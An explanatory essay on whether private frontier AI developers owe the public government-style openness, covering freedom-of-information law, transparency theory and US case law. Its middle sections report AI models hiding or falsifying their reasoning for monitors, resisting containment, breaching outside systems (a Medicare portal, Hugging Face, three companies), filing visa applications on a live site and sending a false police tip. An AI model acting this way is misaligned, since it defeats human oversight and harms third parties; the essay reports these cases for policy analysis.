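# Do private AI developers owe the public the openness that governments owe?

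## Freedom-of-information laws and what AI developers keep private

A freedom-of-information law lets anyone request records from a public body, which must release them unless a legal exemption applies. Most countries have such a law. The usual reasoning is that a government works for its citizens and keeps its records on their behalf. These laws mostly don't cover companies.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold test results, incident records and unreleased systems that are relevant to the safety of people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Some people think such a company owes the public the same openness that a government does. Others think it owes less, or owes openness to a regulator rather than to the public. The answer depends largely on why governments owe openness and what that duty requires of them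 in practice.

### How a request works

The US Freedom of Information Act, for example, sets out each step of a request in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. "Any person" may make a request, citizen or not, although US intelligence agencies may not release records to foreign governments. Requesters must reasonably describe the records they want and follow the agency's published rules on fees and procedure. They need not give a reason, though commercial users pay higher fees than journalists, and someone who shows a threat to life or safety can move up the queue.

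The agency has 20 working days to decide, and can usually take up to ten more if the search is very large or another agency has an interest in the records. It must release the records unless another law forbids disclosure or it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that one of nine exemptions protects. Even then, it must consider partial release, remove the exempt passages and hand over the rest. *Freedom of Information*, Mendel's 2008 survey of 14 countries' laws for UNESCO, gives the general principle that public bodies hold information as custodians, so the public may see it unless an overriding public interest favours secrecy.

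The nine exemptions cover:

- properly classified defence and foreign-policy information
- internal personnel rules
- matters that another statute keeps secret
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone else
- internal memoranda that an opponent in court could not obtain
- personal privacy
- certain law-enforcement records
- reports on the supervision of banks
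- geological data about wells

Because of the exemption for commercial information, a report that a company files with a federal agency does not automatically become public.

If the agency refuses, the requester has at least 90 days to appeal to its head, who must rule within 20 working days. After that, the requester can sue in a federal district court. The judge reviews the matter from scratch and may read the disputed records in private, and the agency must justify its refusal. If the agency misses its deadline for answering the original request, the requester can sue without appealing first.

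According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 FOIA requests in fiscal 2025 and closed 1,635,055. They closed about half of those for procedural reasons, most often because they found no records. Of the 824,767 requests they decided on the substance, agencies granted 18.9% in full and 74.8% in part, and refused 6.3% outright. Privacy made up 61% of the exemptions they cited, trade secrets and commercial information 0.68%, and classified information 0.21%. Those shares partly reflect which agencies get the requests, since the Department of Homeland Security alone received 60% of them.

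Delay is the chronic problem. Simple requests took an average of 49 days, and 339,671 requests were past the legal deadline at the end of the year, 27% more than a year earlier. The system employed the equivalent of about 4,800 full-time staff and cost about $661 million. Fees recovered less than 0.5% of that cost.

Agencies must also publish some records without waiting for a request, including final rulings, policy statements, staff manuals that affect the public, and any releasable record that people have already requested three times. All these duties apply to "agencies", which means executive departments, the military, independent regulators and corporations that the government owns or controls. The Act excludes Congress, the federal courts and many White House offices, according to the National Archives' *FOIA Resources*, and the states have their own laws. FOIA Wiki's *FOIA Basics*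 states that the Act does not cover private corporations either. The Act comes closest to reaching them when a contractor manages records for an agency, because those records still count as the agency's.

### From Sweden to 140 countries

Sweden passed the first freedom-of-information law in 1766. *The Constitutional Right to Information* (Peled and Rabin, 2011) lists only Colombia, in 1888, and Finland as having followed by 1951. The United States enacted its law in 1966. It had amended the law five times by 2002, according to the statutory history in EPIC's *The Freedom of Information Act* (2008).

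Freedom-of-information laws spread rapidly only after 1990. Mendel counts 13 countries with national laws in 1990 and more than 70 by 2008. Mendel attributes the growth partly to the transitions to democracy after 1990 and partly to information technology, which made official information more useful to ordinary people. By September 2025 the total was 140, according to the UNCAC Coalition's *Celebrating International Universal Access to Information Day 2025* (2025), which adds that many of these laws have crucial weaknesses. The United Nations (2025) reported that more than 50 countries still had none.

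### Four arguments for making governments open

Peled and Rabin argue that constitutions should protect access to information, and both held posts in an Israeli group that campaigns for it. They therefore write as advocates, but they distinguish four arguments that people often treat as one.

Peled and Rabin call the first argument political-democratic. Citizens who govern themselves need to know what their government is doing so that they can judge it at elections and get issues onto the public agenda. Peled and Rabin quote James Madison, who wrote in 1822 that popular government without popular information is "a Prologue to a Farce or a Tragedy". Their main modern example is the Iraq war. In 2004 the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, requested Pentagon documents on the planning of troop levels. The documents were released only in January 2007, more than two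 years later. They included a military forecast that about 5,000 American soldiers would be in Iraq by December 2006, when the actual number was about 134,000. Voters could now compare the plan with the result.

The instrumental argument is that an individual who has a right also has a claim to whatever they need to use it. Peled and Rabin compare access to official information to basic education, which some lawyers treat as a constitutional right because nobody can use a vote properly without it. Modern states owe people services by law and punish them for failing in their duties, so the contents of an official file can greatly affect a person's life. Someone who is refused a benefit, for example, can hardly contest the refusal without seeing the rule and the facts that the agency relied on.

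According to the proprietary argument, the public already owns government information, because officials gather it in working hours that taxpayers fund and hold it as trustees. Peled and Rabin cite as an example the Australian Law Reform Commission, which described the government's information as a national resource and officials as its "trustees" for the Australian people. On this view, only the interests of the other owners can justify limiting an owner's access. Peled and Rabin concede that ownership cannot explain why most freedom-of-information laws also give access to foreigners, who neither own the records nor paid for them. They rely on the instrumental argument to explain that access.

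The oversight argument also treats officials as trustees but draws a different conclusion. The beneficiaries of a trust may check on the trustee without first suspecting theft, and they may object to honest decisions that turned out badly. The public may likewise demand better decisions than the reasonable ones a court would usually leave alone. An example is the British parliamentary expenses scandal. After a four-year fight over access, hundreds of thousands of records came out and showed that members of parliament had claimed public money for private costs, from dog food to pay-per-view pornography.

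Peled and Rabin also point to Sweden and Finland, which adopted freedom-of-information laws early and have very little corruption, but that pattern does not show whether the laws or the low corruption came first. They cite an analysis of 107 countries by Catharina Lindstedt and Daniel Naurin, which concluded that transparency does not reliably reduce corruption by itself and becomes effective alongside free elections, when people can act on what the records show.

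The ownership and oversight arguments both assume a trustee, and the political-democratic argument assumes a public that governs itself. The instrumental argument requires only that a person has a right they cannot exercise without a particular record.

### What frontier developers know that outsiders do not

A developer can run a model inside the company long before selling it, or without ever selling it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety research group Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define this practice, internal deployment, as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. They acknowledged a significant gap in public information about the practice and expected it to grow. A system that can automate AI research gives its owner a lead over competitors, and the owner may prefer not to share it.

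By November 2026 safety had become another reason to hold models back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an article for the news site Axios based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. According to the sources, the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

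Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work.

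Outsiders know that these models exist and have seen some of what they can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. But outsiders depend on unnamed insiders for accounts of the tests and the arguments over release. Axios published no test records, and the replies it printed contained none, so readers cannot tell how often a model escaped control, under what conditions, or how much those conditions resembled ordinary use. The companies have the evidence that would help show whether the fears are well founded or exaggerated.

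AI developers also hold private knowledge of security incidents. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers on a scale that no public list matches. The cases that have become public were often disclosed late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, had breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

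Sometimes the developer also does not know what its model has done. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) discusses this case alongside another that Anthropic disclosed, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and notified the police in early October. A duty to disclose would have changed little in the first two months of that case, but a duty to monitor might have led Anthropic to detect the tip sooner.

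### What US law leaves undisclosed

Nobody can use the US Freedom of Information Act to get these records from the companies. Other laws require only some of this disclosure. In the Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (September 2026), Merken and Scarcella found no broad US requirement that developers tell the public about dangerous model behaviour, alarming new capabilities or deceptive conduct before concrete harm occurs.

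Existing disclosure duties each depend on a particular kind of injury. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This rule has applied to Anthropic since its stock-market listing. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and federal statutes add duties in fields such as health care and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products, including by concealing known weaknesses, but this power does not include a set list of what developers must publish.

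Suppose a model tries and fails to evade its overseers during an internal test. No personal data leaks, no customer is harmed, and nothing about the attempt would move the company's share price. Merken and Scarcella conclude that the company may have no clear obligation to disclose the attempt. Yet outsiders could learn the most about where the technology is heading from events like this.

California and a few other states had already passed AI transparency laws. The federal position shifted somewhat in October, when a White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and three federal agencies published practices for handling them, as Hoefer describes. Those practices are voluntary, and reports go to federal officials. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal statute that clearly requires a company to report that a model has broken out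 of its controls.

### Four things that "transparency" can mean

People who want to extend transparency to AI developers may have quite different arrangements in mind. One is to make companies answer records requests, as government agencies do. Outsiders could then choose what to ask, and could request documents that the company would never have thought, or wished, to publish. This system would need exemptions, staff to apply them, appeals and courts. If any person could file a request, the company's competitors could too.

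Another option is to require companies to publish set reports, for example on their safety tests or on each serious incident. Mendel lists the obligation to publish as a separate principle from the handling of requests. Everyone gets the same information at the same time, and nobody has to know what to ask for. But whoever designs the report decides what goes in it, and the company chooses the words. Anthropic voluntarily published a report of this type on its own models' breakouts.

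A publicity duty is a duty to make information available to the general public, not only to owners, customers or officials. Information requests and required public reports both serve it. Regulator-only reporting does not, because the government body that receives the information keeps it from the public. Officials can act on what they learn, and a company can give them details that would be dangerous to publish. But citizens have to trust that the officials understood the report and acted on it. If a citizen asks the agency for a copy, the exemption for confidential commercial information may well block the request.

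A company can also let outside reviewers examine its records or systems and reach their own judgment. OpenAI did so after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Stix and colleagues propose an option between outside review and reporting only to regulators, in which developers would share the capabilities, test results and safety measures of their internal systems with selected parties, including cleared staff and government agencies. How much the public gains from a review depends most on whether the reviewers may publish their findings and whether the company chooses the reviewers.

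An argument for one of these arrangements may not support another. A well-informed regulator might be enough if the aim is for somebody competent to be able to stop a dangerous model. But confidential reports don't give voters the facts they would need to judge AI policy, so they don't help if that is the concern.

### Moral and legal duties

A company has a legal duty to disclose when a statute, regulation, contract or court order requires it and someone can enforce the requirement. It has a moral duty when it ought to disclose regardless of what the law requires. The Australian case shows that a company can have one duty without the other. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the breach and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. No US federal law clearly obliged it to report the breach. The apology makes sense only if the company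 had some duty that did not come from such a law.

The gap in US law therefore does not settle what developers owe. Even if a developer ought to publish its test results, that does not settle whether the law should require it. A legislature still has to ask what a rule would cost, whether anyone could enforce it and whether the courts would uphold it. Some legal duties also have only a loose moral counterpart. For example, nobody owed investors an answer in exactly four business days until a regulator set that deadline.

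It also matters to whom a company owes the information. Few would deny that a developer should warn a government whose website its agent has breached, or a police force that has received a false tip from its model. The developer can fulfil these duties to the affected parties with a private message. A duty to publish extends to people who are unaffected by its models and may never deal with the company, and this wider duty is hard to establish for a private firm.

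## The view that only the state owes the public its records

Some people hold that a private firm has no such wider duty, because openness is something officials owe to the people they work for. Citizens choose the government, pay for it and must obey its laws. A company's managers work for its owners, who put up the money and can replace them. The public has not hired the company or given it power over anyone, so on this view it has no more claim to the company's files than to a private person's.

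People who hold this view can accept that companies must not injure or deceive anyone, and that a legislature may order a company to publish particular facts. They deny only that the public has a claim to a company's records before a law grants one.

### Officials as the citizens' agents

Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, treats the right to know as a right of citizenship. It is a special right, one that arises from a particular relation, here between citizens and their state, unlike the general rights people hold simply as human beings. In a representative democracy, this relation resembles that of principal and agent, because citizens empower representatives to act for them and the representatives must account for what they do.

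Officials do all their official work on the citizens' behalf, so citizens have a right to scrutinise all of it. But this right covers only those who act on their behalf. A client can ask their own lawyer to account for every hour spent on a case, but cannot ask the same of a stranger's lawyer, even if the stranger's case will affect them. Most people's relation to an AI developer is like their relation to the stranger's lawyer. Some are customers and have claims under a contract, but a subscription does not make the company their representative.

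The legal scholar David Ardia finds the same boundary in the US Constitution in *Popular Sovereignty and a Right to Know About the Government* (2025). He imagines a president who closes all executive records and a friendly Congress that repeals the Freedom of Information Act. He argues that the public would still have a right to know, even without any disclosure statute, because the people are sovereign and cannot check a government they know nothing about. He limits this right to government information, and to as much of it as self-government requires.

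Mathiesen (2008), in *Access to Information as a Human Right*, argues that people have the right as human beings rather than as citizens, but still places the matching duties on governments. Mokrosinska also considers this argument. People need certain information to make their own choices, and in modern societies governments hold some of it. But people disagree about what anyone needs to know, so Mokrosinska concludes that national legislation has to settle the matter. In 2013, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Belgrade organisation that wanted files from Serbia's intelligence agency. The court relied on an earlier order by Serbia's own information commissioner to release them.

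The citizenship argument supports the state-only view better than the human-rights argument does, because it depends on the government working for its citizens. If people instead have a right to information because they need it to run their lives, it is not obvious why that right should cover only information held by governments, and South Africa's law does give access to some privately held records.

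### How the same relation limits the right

Citizens appoint their representatives but must also obey them. Mokrosinska takes this point from the political scientists Bernard Manin, Adam Przeworski and Susan Stokes, who observe that in politics "our agents are our rulers". The rules these agents make include rules about who may see what information.

Mokrosinska defends state secrecy by appealing to the authority of democratic law. A democratic law binds even those who think it mistaken, because a legitimate authority made it by a proper procedure. Citizens therefore do not have to assess a policy's content to authorise it, so they do not have to know it either. They can approve the rules under which officials make policy, including rules that let officials classify some of it. A secret policy can then be as legitimate as a public one, provided that officials stay within the limits citizens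 have set and that someone can hold them to account.

The defence covers only what political theorists call shallow secrets, where people know that the state has classified something but not what it is. With a deep secret, people do not know that the secret exists. Mokrosinska reasons that a state cannot expect citizens to respect a restriction it has never told them about.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that citizens need not assess a policy to the claim that they need not know about it. A voter may accept a tax law without judging it wise, but citizens who set limits on secret policy need some way to find out whether officials keep to them. Mokrosinska relies on later declassification and on oversight committees that meet in private, but concedes that committee members may defer to ministers of their own party and that an agency may hand over only the documents that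 suit it.

Mokrosinska's argument is about states, and a company could not easily use it. Citizens have not authorised a developer to rule them, so it cannot say that they have authorised its secrets. But they have not appointed it as their agent either, so they lack the claim to openness that authorised secrecy would limit. The company needs a different defence of its secrecy, and the usual one is that private parties need no permission to withhold information.

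### Why private silence needs less justification

In a liberal society, the state has to justify keeping secrets, but private people do not. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a requester does not have to give a reason, and an agency that refuses must defend its refusal. But someone who wants to read a stranger's letters has to give a reason, and the stranger can refuse without explaining why.

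It is less clear that companies deserve the same protection. Mokrosinska's companion article, *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018), defends the privacy scholar Alan Westin's idea that groups can have privacy of their own. An organisation with a decision-making procedure can act on reasons that differ from those of its members, and privacy protects its decisions from outside interference. A group can also lose privacy when none of its members does. In an example Mokrosinska borrows, a newspaper publishes a society's secret rituals without naming anyone who took part.

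Governments and parliaments are organised groups too, but Mokrosinska argues that they cannot claim privacy against citizens because they are accountable to them. By this reasoning, a company could keep its privacy because it is not accountable to the general public in that way.

Even if developers have a right to privacy, that right may not cover all their records. Mokrosinska suggests that an organisation has a right to privacy only while its actions are morally permissible, and gives the Mafia as an example of one without that right. The article also quotes a definition of privacy as covering matters "beyond the legitimate concern of others". Salary negotiations at an AI company fit that definition, but a test in which a model escaped its controls probably does not if a similar escape could harm people outside the company. Even if the company has no right to hide the test, it may not owe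 the record to everyone. It might owe only a warning to the people at risk, or access to an inspector.

Calland, in *Non-State Actors & Multilateral Actors*, objects to treating companies like people at all. Against the traditional belief that what is private should stay secret unless its owners decide otherwise, Calland points out that states chartered early trading companies to do work that seemed too risky or expensive for individuals or governments. States gave these companies privileges such as limited liability, which means that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. A company's secrecy then looks more like part of a bargain with the public than a natural right.

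In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), the US Supreme Court ruled that an individual may refuse to answer incriminating questions, but called a corporation "a creature of the State" that the legislature has a right to investigate. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), it ruled that a corporation must submit its books whenever the authorities properly require them, even if the inquiry may uncover crimes.

A company's silence therefore has weaker protection than a person's. But these rulings gave legislatures and other authorities, not the public, the power to inspect company records. The argument from limited liability falls short in the same way. The state granted that privilege and can attach conditions, including disclosure, but a company can hardly breach a condition that no legislature has attached.

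### Ownership and oversight outside government

The arguments that treat officials as the public's trustees do not apply to companies without changes. Peled and Rabin liken an agency that keeps its records to itself to one that spends public money for its own benefit. The comparison works because taxes paid for the records and officials gathered them for the public. A developer's staff produce test results for their employer, with money from investors and customers. Those customers paid to use a model, just as train passengers pay for a journey and not for access to the railway's accounts.

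The oversight argument has a counterpart inside a company, where directors answer to shareholders. But Peled and Rabin also say the public can demand better than reasonable decisions from officials, which would be strange to demand of a private firm. Outsiders can insist that a bakery's bread be safe to eat, but not that it be the best bread the bakery could have made. Outsiders mostly want safety from AI developers too, and they can demand it without anyone being the public's trustee.

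To restore the missing link, some people point to public subsidies, government contracts or the public's contribution to training data.

### Public money and *Forsham v. Harris*

In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the subsidy argument in a case whose facts favoured it. In 1959 private doctors and scientists formed the University Group Diabetes Program to compare five treatments. They followed more than 1,000 patients at 12 clinics for five to eight years and produced over 55 million records. Federal grants of about $15 million paid for the whole study. In 1970 the group reported that patients taking the drug tolbutamide had a higher risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. It later reported a similar danger with phenformin, another diabetes drug.

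The findings divided the medical profession. An association of doctors critical of the study asked for the raw data, and the researchers refused. The doctors then requested the data from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare under the Freedom of Information Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already relied on the study to propose warning labels. In 1977, while the case was in the courts, the department's secretary suspended the drug phenformin, partly because of the study. The final order withdrawing phenformin in 1978 did not rest substantially on the study.

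The justices ruled, seven to two, that the data were not "agency records" and that the department did not have to produce them. The doctors had argued that the government paid for and supervised the study, could have taken the data at any time, and had relied on the results. The majority found all three grounds insufficient. Congress had left grant recipients out of the Act's definition of an agency, so the majority would not let requesters obtain their files indirectly.

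A document counts as an agency record only if an agency created or obtained it. The majority thought a right to obtain it was not enough, because the government has such rights over the papers of taxpayers, employers and many others. The institute that funded the diabetes study had some 18,000 other research grants outstanding. The doctors did get the small sample of the data that the FDA had copied during an audit.

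Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected that the majority had considered the three grounds separately, although their strength lay in their combination. Nobody could evaluate the government's action on the drugs without the data behind the study. Brennan thought secrecy "no less destructive of democracy" when practised by private organisations serving an agency. He would have weighed how much a record helps people understand the government, who prompted and paid for it, and how closely an agency supervised and controlled it.

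Yet Brennan's test would be little help to someone who wants to understand a company. Brennan wrote that the Act protects no public interest in a record that explains only how a private body works. The majority and the dissent disagreed about how much of what private bodies do counts as government activity, but both understood the Act's purpose as exposing government activity.

Under the ruling, an agency can rely on a company's published safety report without ever asking for the underlying data, so the public can't get them. This is a problem even for people who think only the state owes openness, because the state's decision depends on those data.

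### The Shelby Amendment

*Forsham* decided only what Congress had enacted and left open what researchers owe the taxpayers who fund them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Access to Data from Federally Funded Research* (2013), Congress returned to the subject in 1998 after a dispute over air pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency was tightening its air-quality standards, and much of the dispute was about Harvard's Six Cities study, a federally funded project linking particulate pollution to health. Industry groups asked to review the data, but the researchers refused because they had promised their subjects confidentiality.

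Congress responded with the Shelby Amendment, a spending-law rider named after Senator Richard Shelby. It told the Office of Management and Budget to make agencies release "all data produced under an award" through freedom-of-information procedures. Supporters used both trustee arguments, saying that taxpayers had paid for the data and that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to check the evidence for it.

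The budget office received more than 9,000 comments on its first draft and settled on a much narrower rule than the amendment's wording suggested. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Intangible property* section, covers only data behind published findings that an agency has used in an action with the force of law. It excludes trade secrets, commercial information and details that would identify research subjects. The grant recipient also keeps title to the intangible property it acquires under the grant.

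Few people seem to have used the rule. Agencies received 42 requests under it in the first three years, and none met its criteria. The Congressional Research Service also cites a study that found only two requests to the Environmental Protection Agency between 2002 and 2012, both successful, but warns that public information about the rule's effects is limited. Requests may also have become less necessary because researchers were sharing more data for other reasons.

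The most important limit for an AI company is that the rule was written for non-profit bodies. The National Academies note that it did not cover federally funded research by for-profit firms. The health department's grant rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pre-Federal Award Requirements and Contents of Federal Awards*, still expressly exempt for-profit recipients. If a university uses a grant from that department to study a medical AI model, and a regulator relies on the published result, the university may have to hand over its data, while a company that did the same study with the same grant would not have to.

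The amendment does show that a legislature can turn public funding into a duty to the public, but the duty applies only if the government has also used the findings to make law. The moral argument from subsidy has a similar limit. A public grant for safety research gives taxpayers a reason to expect the results of that research, but much less reason to expect the records of models that the company built with its investors' money.

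### Government contracts and public data

The government gets something more definite from a contract than from a grant. Federal law requires agencies to use procurement contracts when they mainly want to acquire goods or services for the government's own use, and grants when they want to support a public purpose. If an agency buys an evaluation of a model, its copy is an agency record that anyone can request, subject to the exemptions. But the public has a claim only to what the government bought. A ministry that buys 500 laptops does not acquire the manufacturer's design files, and much the same is true of a government that buys a chatbot from an AI developer. Contractors that perform a function of the state, such as running a prison, are a harder case.

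The argument from public data is that the public may have a share in AI models because developers train them on enormous quantities of text and images that ordinary people made. This resembles the proprietary argument for open government, but developers are again not trustees. They collected the training data for their own purposes, and the people who made it did not, as a public, entrust it to them. Particular authors may have claims to payment, credit or removal of their work, but those claims belong to the authors rather than to the public.

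It is also unclear why a share in the product would entitle the public to the company's files. Such a share might justify publishing a list of the training material or taxing the profits, but it is a much weaker reason to publish incident reports written by the developer's own staff. Historians who work in public archives, for example, do not owe the public their notes. The argument is stronger where people had no practical way to keep their work out of the training data, but then the complaint is about consent, and publishing safety tests would not resolve it.

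### Control through legislation

On the state-only view, the public controls companies through its legislators, who can ban a practice, require a licence or order firms to publish specified facts. Calland notes that legislators have usually imposed disclosure rules on companies after a crisis or disaster. After the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, for example, the US Congress made manufacturers report their releases of dangerous chemicals.

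Calland thinks the result is piecemeal and its philosophical basis uncertain. A defender of the state-only view could reply that it should be piecemeal, because legislators then identify each risk, decide which facts people need, and answer to voters if they choose badly. A general right to request files doesn't require anyone to make that judgment. For example, the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds used Georgia's open-records law to seek data from a study in which young children recognised its cartoon camel and linked it to cigarettes. The researcher refused to let the company identify and interview the children, and later resigned and abandoned that line of work.

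The problem with relying on legislators is that they cannot ask for what they do not know exists. The distinction between shallow and deep secrets applies to companies as well. Legislators can ask about a developer's unreleased models if they know the developer runs them, but they are unlikely to legislate about a kind of failure they have never heard of, and voters who have not heard of it either will not blame them.

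Defenders answer that legislatures can investigate. A committee can subpoena documents, and under *Hale* and *Wilson* a corporation cannot refuse on the ground that they would incriminate it. At a hearing, members can ask what has alarmed the company's staff, which may reveal something nobody knew to ask about specifically. Employees can also come forward. The Axios report on the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI relied on insiders, and once it was published, legislators knew roughly what to demand.

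This answer works best when a danger worries people inside the company enough for someone to speak. Even then, the information may come late. Oversight also depends on legislators who want to use their powers and on companies that comply fully. The weaknesses Mokrosinska concedes in the oversight of intelligence services could appear here too. The remedies Mokrosinska discusses might also apply here, such as opposition members on the committee, panels of independent experts and stronger powers to compel evidence. But no committee can obtain a record that does not exist. For example, a subpoena in August 2026 would have produced nothing about the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic had not yet detected it.

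A public right to request files would only partly solve the problem. Requesters must also describe the records they want, but thousands of journalists, researchers and rivals would think of questions that a single committee would not. Legislators could do better by requiring companies to look for and report every event of a general type, such as a model getting around its controls. They would then need to know only that such events can happen. Such a law is consistent with the state-only view, because the duty would come from the legislature. Until one passes, legislators depend largely on what companies and their employees choose to tell them.

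## The view that firms with public power owe openness

Another view bases the duty of openness on the power officials have over people, rather than on who appointed them. Governments can take land, make rules and punish those who break them, and citizens need to see how officials use these powers. On this view, a company with the same kind of power owes the public similar openness, even though its managers are not the public's agents.

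Quasi-public power is private power that resembles government power in its function, legal privileges or hold over people. Some companies, such as privatised water companies, got this power from the state. Others, perhaps including AI developers, acquired it without anyone delegating it to them. The law has dealt almost entirely with delegated power, while writers on AI worry mostly about power that nobody delegated.

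### Publicity for bankers

Demands for corporate openness are older than the US Freedom of Information Act. Campaigners for open government still quote the remark that sunlight is "the best of disinfectants", which comes from an article about private bankers, *What Publicity Can Do* (Brandeis 1913). Louis Brandeis, a reforming lawyer who later joined the US Supreme Court, complained that a few investment banks controlled companies' access to capital and charged heavily for it. When the Interboro Railway borrowed $170 million, J.P. Morgan & Co. took $5.1 million, mostly for getting others to underwrite and sell the bonds. Fees like this made the bankers rich, and they used the money to buy control of more banks and insurers.

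Brandeis wanted every advertisement for a bond or share to state in large type what the banker was making from it. He expected investors to refuse to buy when the fee was excessive, which would bring fees down and take away one source of the bankers' power. Something similar seemed to have happened in London that spring, when the public bought only about a tenth of nine large loan issues. The *Daily Mail* reported that investors expected the underwriters to use their commissions to sell more cheaply later.

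In *Other People's Money*, Brandeis wrote that investment bankers had acquired control "so extensive as to menace the public welfare". He thought that filing the figures on their charges with officials would be nearly useless, like a food law that made a manufacturer deposit its list of ingredients with a government department but let it leave the list off the label. He also thought investors should not be able to waive the disclosure, because the whole public had an interest in ending the bankers' charges.

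Many American reformers of the time thought the same way. Pozen, in *Transparency's Ideological Drift*, describes how Theodore Roosevelt promoted publicity to expose and curb corporate abuses, and how the food and drug laws of 1906 made producers label their goods. In 1912 the Progressive Party called for publicity about wages, industrial accidents and any corporate transactions "of public interest". Reformers also wanted more open government, but they put much of their effort into exposing companies. Pozen dates the shift in focus to government to the 1940s, when pro-business conservatives who disliked the New Deal pushed for stricter disclosure rules for regulatory agencies.

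The idea that private firms owe the public openness therefore predates the critics of AI companies. Still, Brandeis and his allies asked legislatures to require the disclosure of particular facts, and someone who thinks that only the state owes the public its records can accept that. The reformers' distinctive claim was that these facts should be public because bankers had power over everyone who needed capital, even though they had not spent taxpayers' money. According to Pozen, reformers such as Woodrow Wilson and his advisers later came to think that publicity alone would not contain big business.

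### What investors get to see

Congress adopted a much broader version of Brandeis's proposal in the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. By then, Pozen writes, reformers had come to see disclosure as a way to protect investors and make markets efficient. This was a narrower aim than reducing the banks' power.

Anyone can read a listed company's filings, so citizens benefit too. But the filings are written for investors, who mainly want to know whether the company will make money and whether its managers are honest. The filings include a danger to other people only if it might also harm the company.

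English water companies must publish accounts as if they were listed, even when they have no listed shares, yet it took years of litigation to establish that the public could demand their environmental information. Ferguson (2019) covers the dispute in a doctoral thesis, *Privatisation and Public Access to Information in the United Kingdom*, and concludes that disclosure meant to reassure investors and promote competition is no substitute for a public right to information.

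US law also uses the number of shareholders to help decide which unlisted companies must report. A company with more than $10 million in assets has to register once it has 2,000 shareholders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and most employee shareholders don't count. In *Frontier AI companies can be worth nearly a trillion dollars*, an opinion article from before Anthropic's listing, Moini objects that a company could be worth $500 billion and stay below that threshold. Moini suggests adding triggers such as valuation, revenue or number of employees, because AI developers now affect many people who own none of their shares.

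That is close to Brandeis's argument from power. But Moini would not change what the reports contain, and calls securities law the wrong tool for regulating AI safety. Under this proposal the public would learn who sits on a developer's board and what its main contracts are, but not how its models behaved in tests.

### When the state hands over power

When a government pays a company to do public work, the public can lose access to records that anyone could once have requested. Columbia Journalism Review's *Corporate Control of Public Information* (2023) describes US agencies that outsource work such as running prisons and then leave the contractors to handle questions about access to records. In Toronto, a public development corporation and Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs agreed to plan a new waterfront district. They did not release the full agreement until the day another one replaced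 it.

Connecticut's courts dealt with an early case of this kind. The town of Woodstock had no public high school, so it sent its children to Woodstock Academy, a private corporation, and paid their fees from taxes. When three members of a taxpayers' association asked for the academy's financial records, it refused. The taxpayers also couldn't vote out the academy's trustees, because former pupils elected them.

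Cotter (1980), in *Board of Trustees of Woodstock Academy v. Freedom of Information Commission*, wrote for the Connecticut Supreme Court that the academy's private status did not settle the matter. The court adopted a test from federal case law, which treats a private body as the "functional equivalent" of a public agency on the strength of four factors:

- whether it performs a governmental function
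- how much of its funding comes from government
- how far the government regulates it or takes part in its work
- whether the government created it

The academy met all four. It provided the free secondary education that the state constitution promises, and local towns paid 95.32% of its operating expenses. It needed the state board of education's approval to receive the fees, and the legislature had chartered it in 1802 to run a school for the area. Cotter thought it would be anomalous if the academy could hide its accounts from the people who funded it, but added that the test should not cover "a truly private entity".

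No single factor is essential. The Connecticut Freedom of Information Commission's *Final Decision FIC2014-245* cites a later ruling that decision-makers must weigh all the factors together. The state's law now applies to a private body only "to the extent" that it is equivalent to an agency (Connecticut General Assembly, 2020). Working closely with government is not enough by itself. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Government service organization not subject to FOI Act* (1996) reports that a Hartford court refused to apply the law to an organisation that trained government employees.

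The EU Court of Justice developed a different test in *Fish Legal* (2013). The British government had privatised the water industry of England and Wales in 1989. Fish Legal, which represents anglers, and a private individual asked water companies for environmental information. The companies supplied it after the legal deadline, and the UK's information commissioner declined to rule on the resulting complaints because he did not regard the companies as public authorities.

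The court held that, for access to environmental information, a private company counts as a public authority if national law entrusts it with services of public interest and gives it "special powers" to perform them. These are powers beyond those available under the normal rules between private parties. The court left Britain's Upper Tribunal to decide whether the water companies had such powers.

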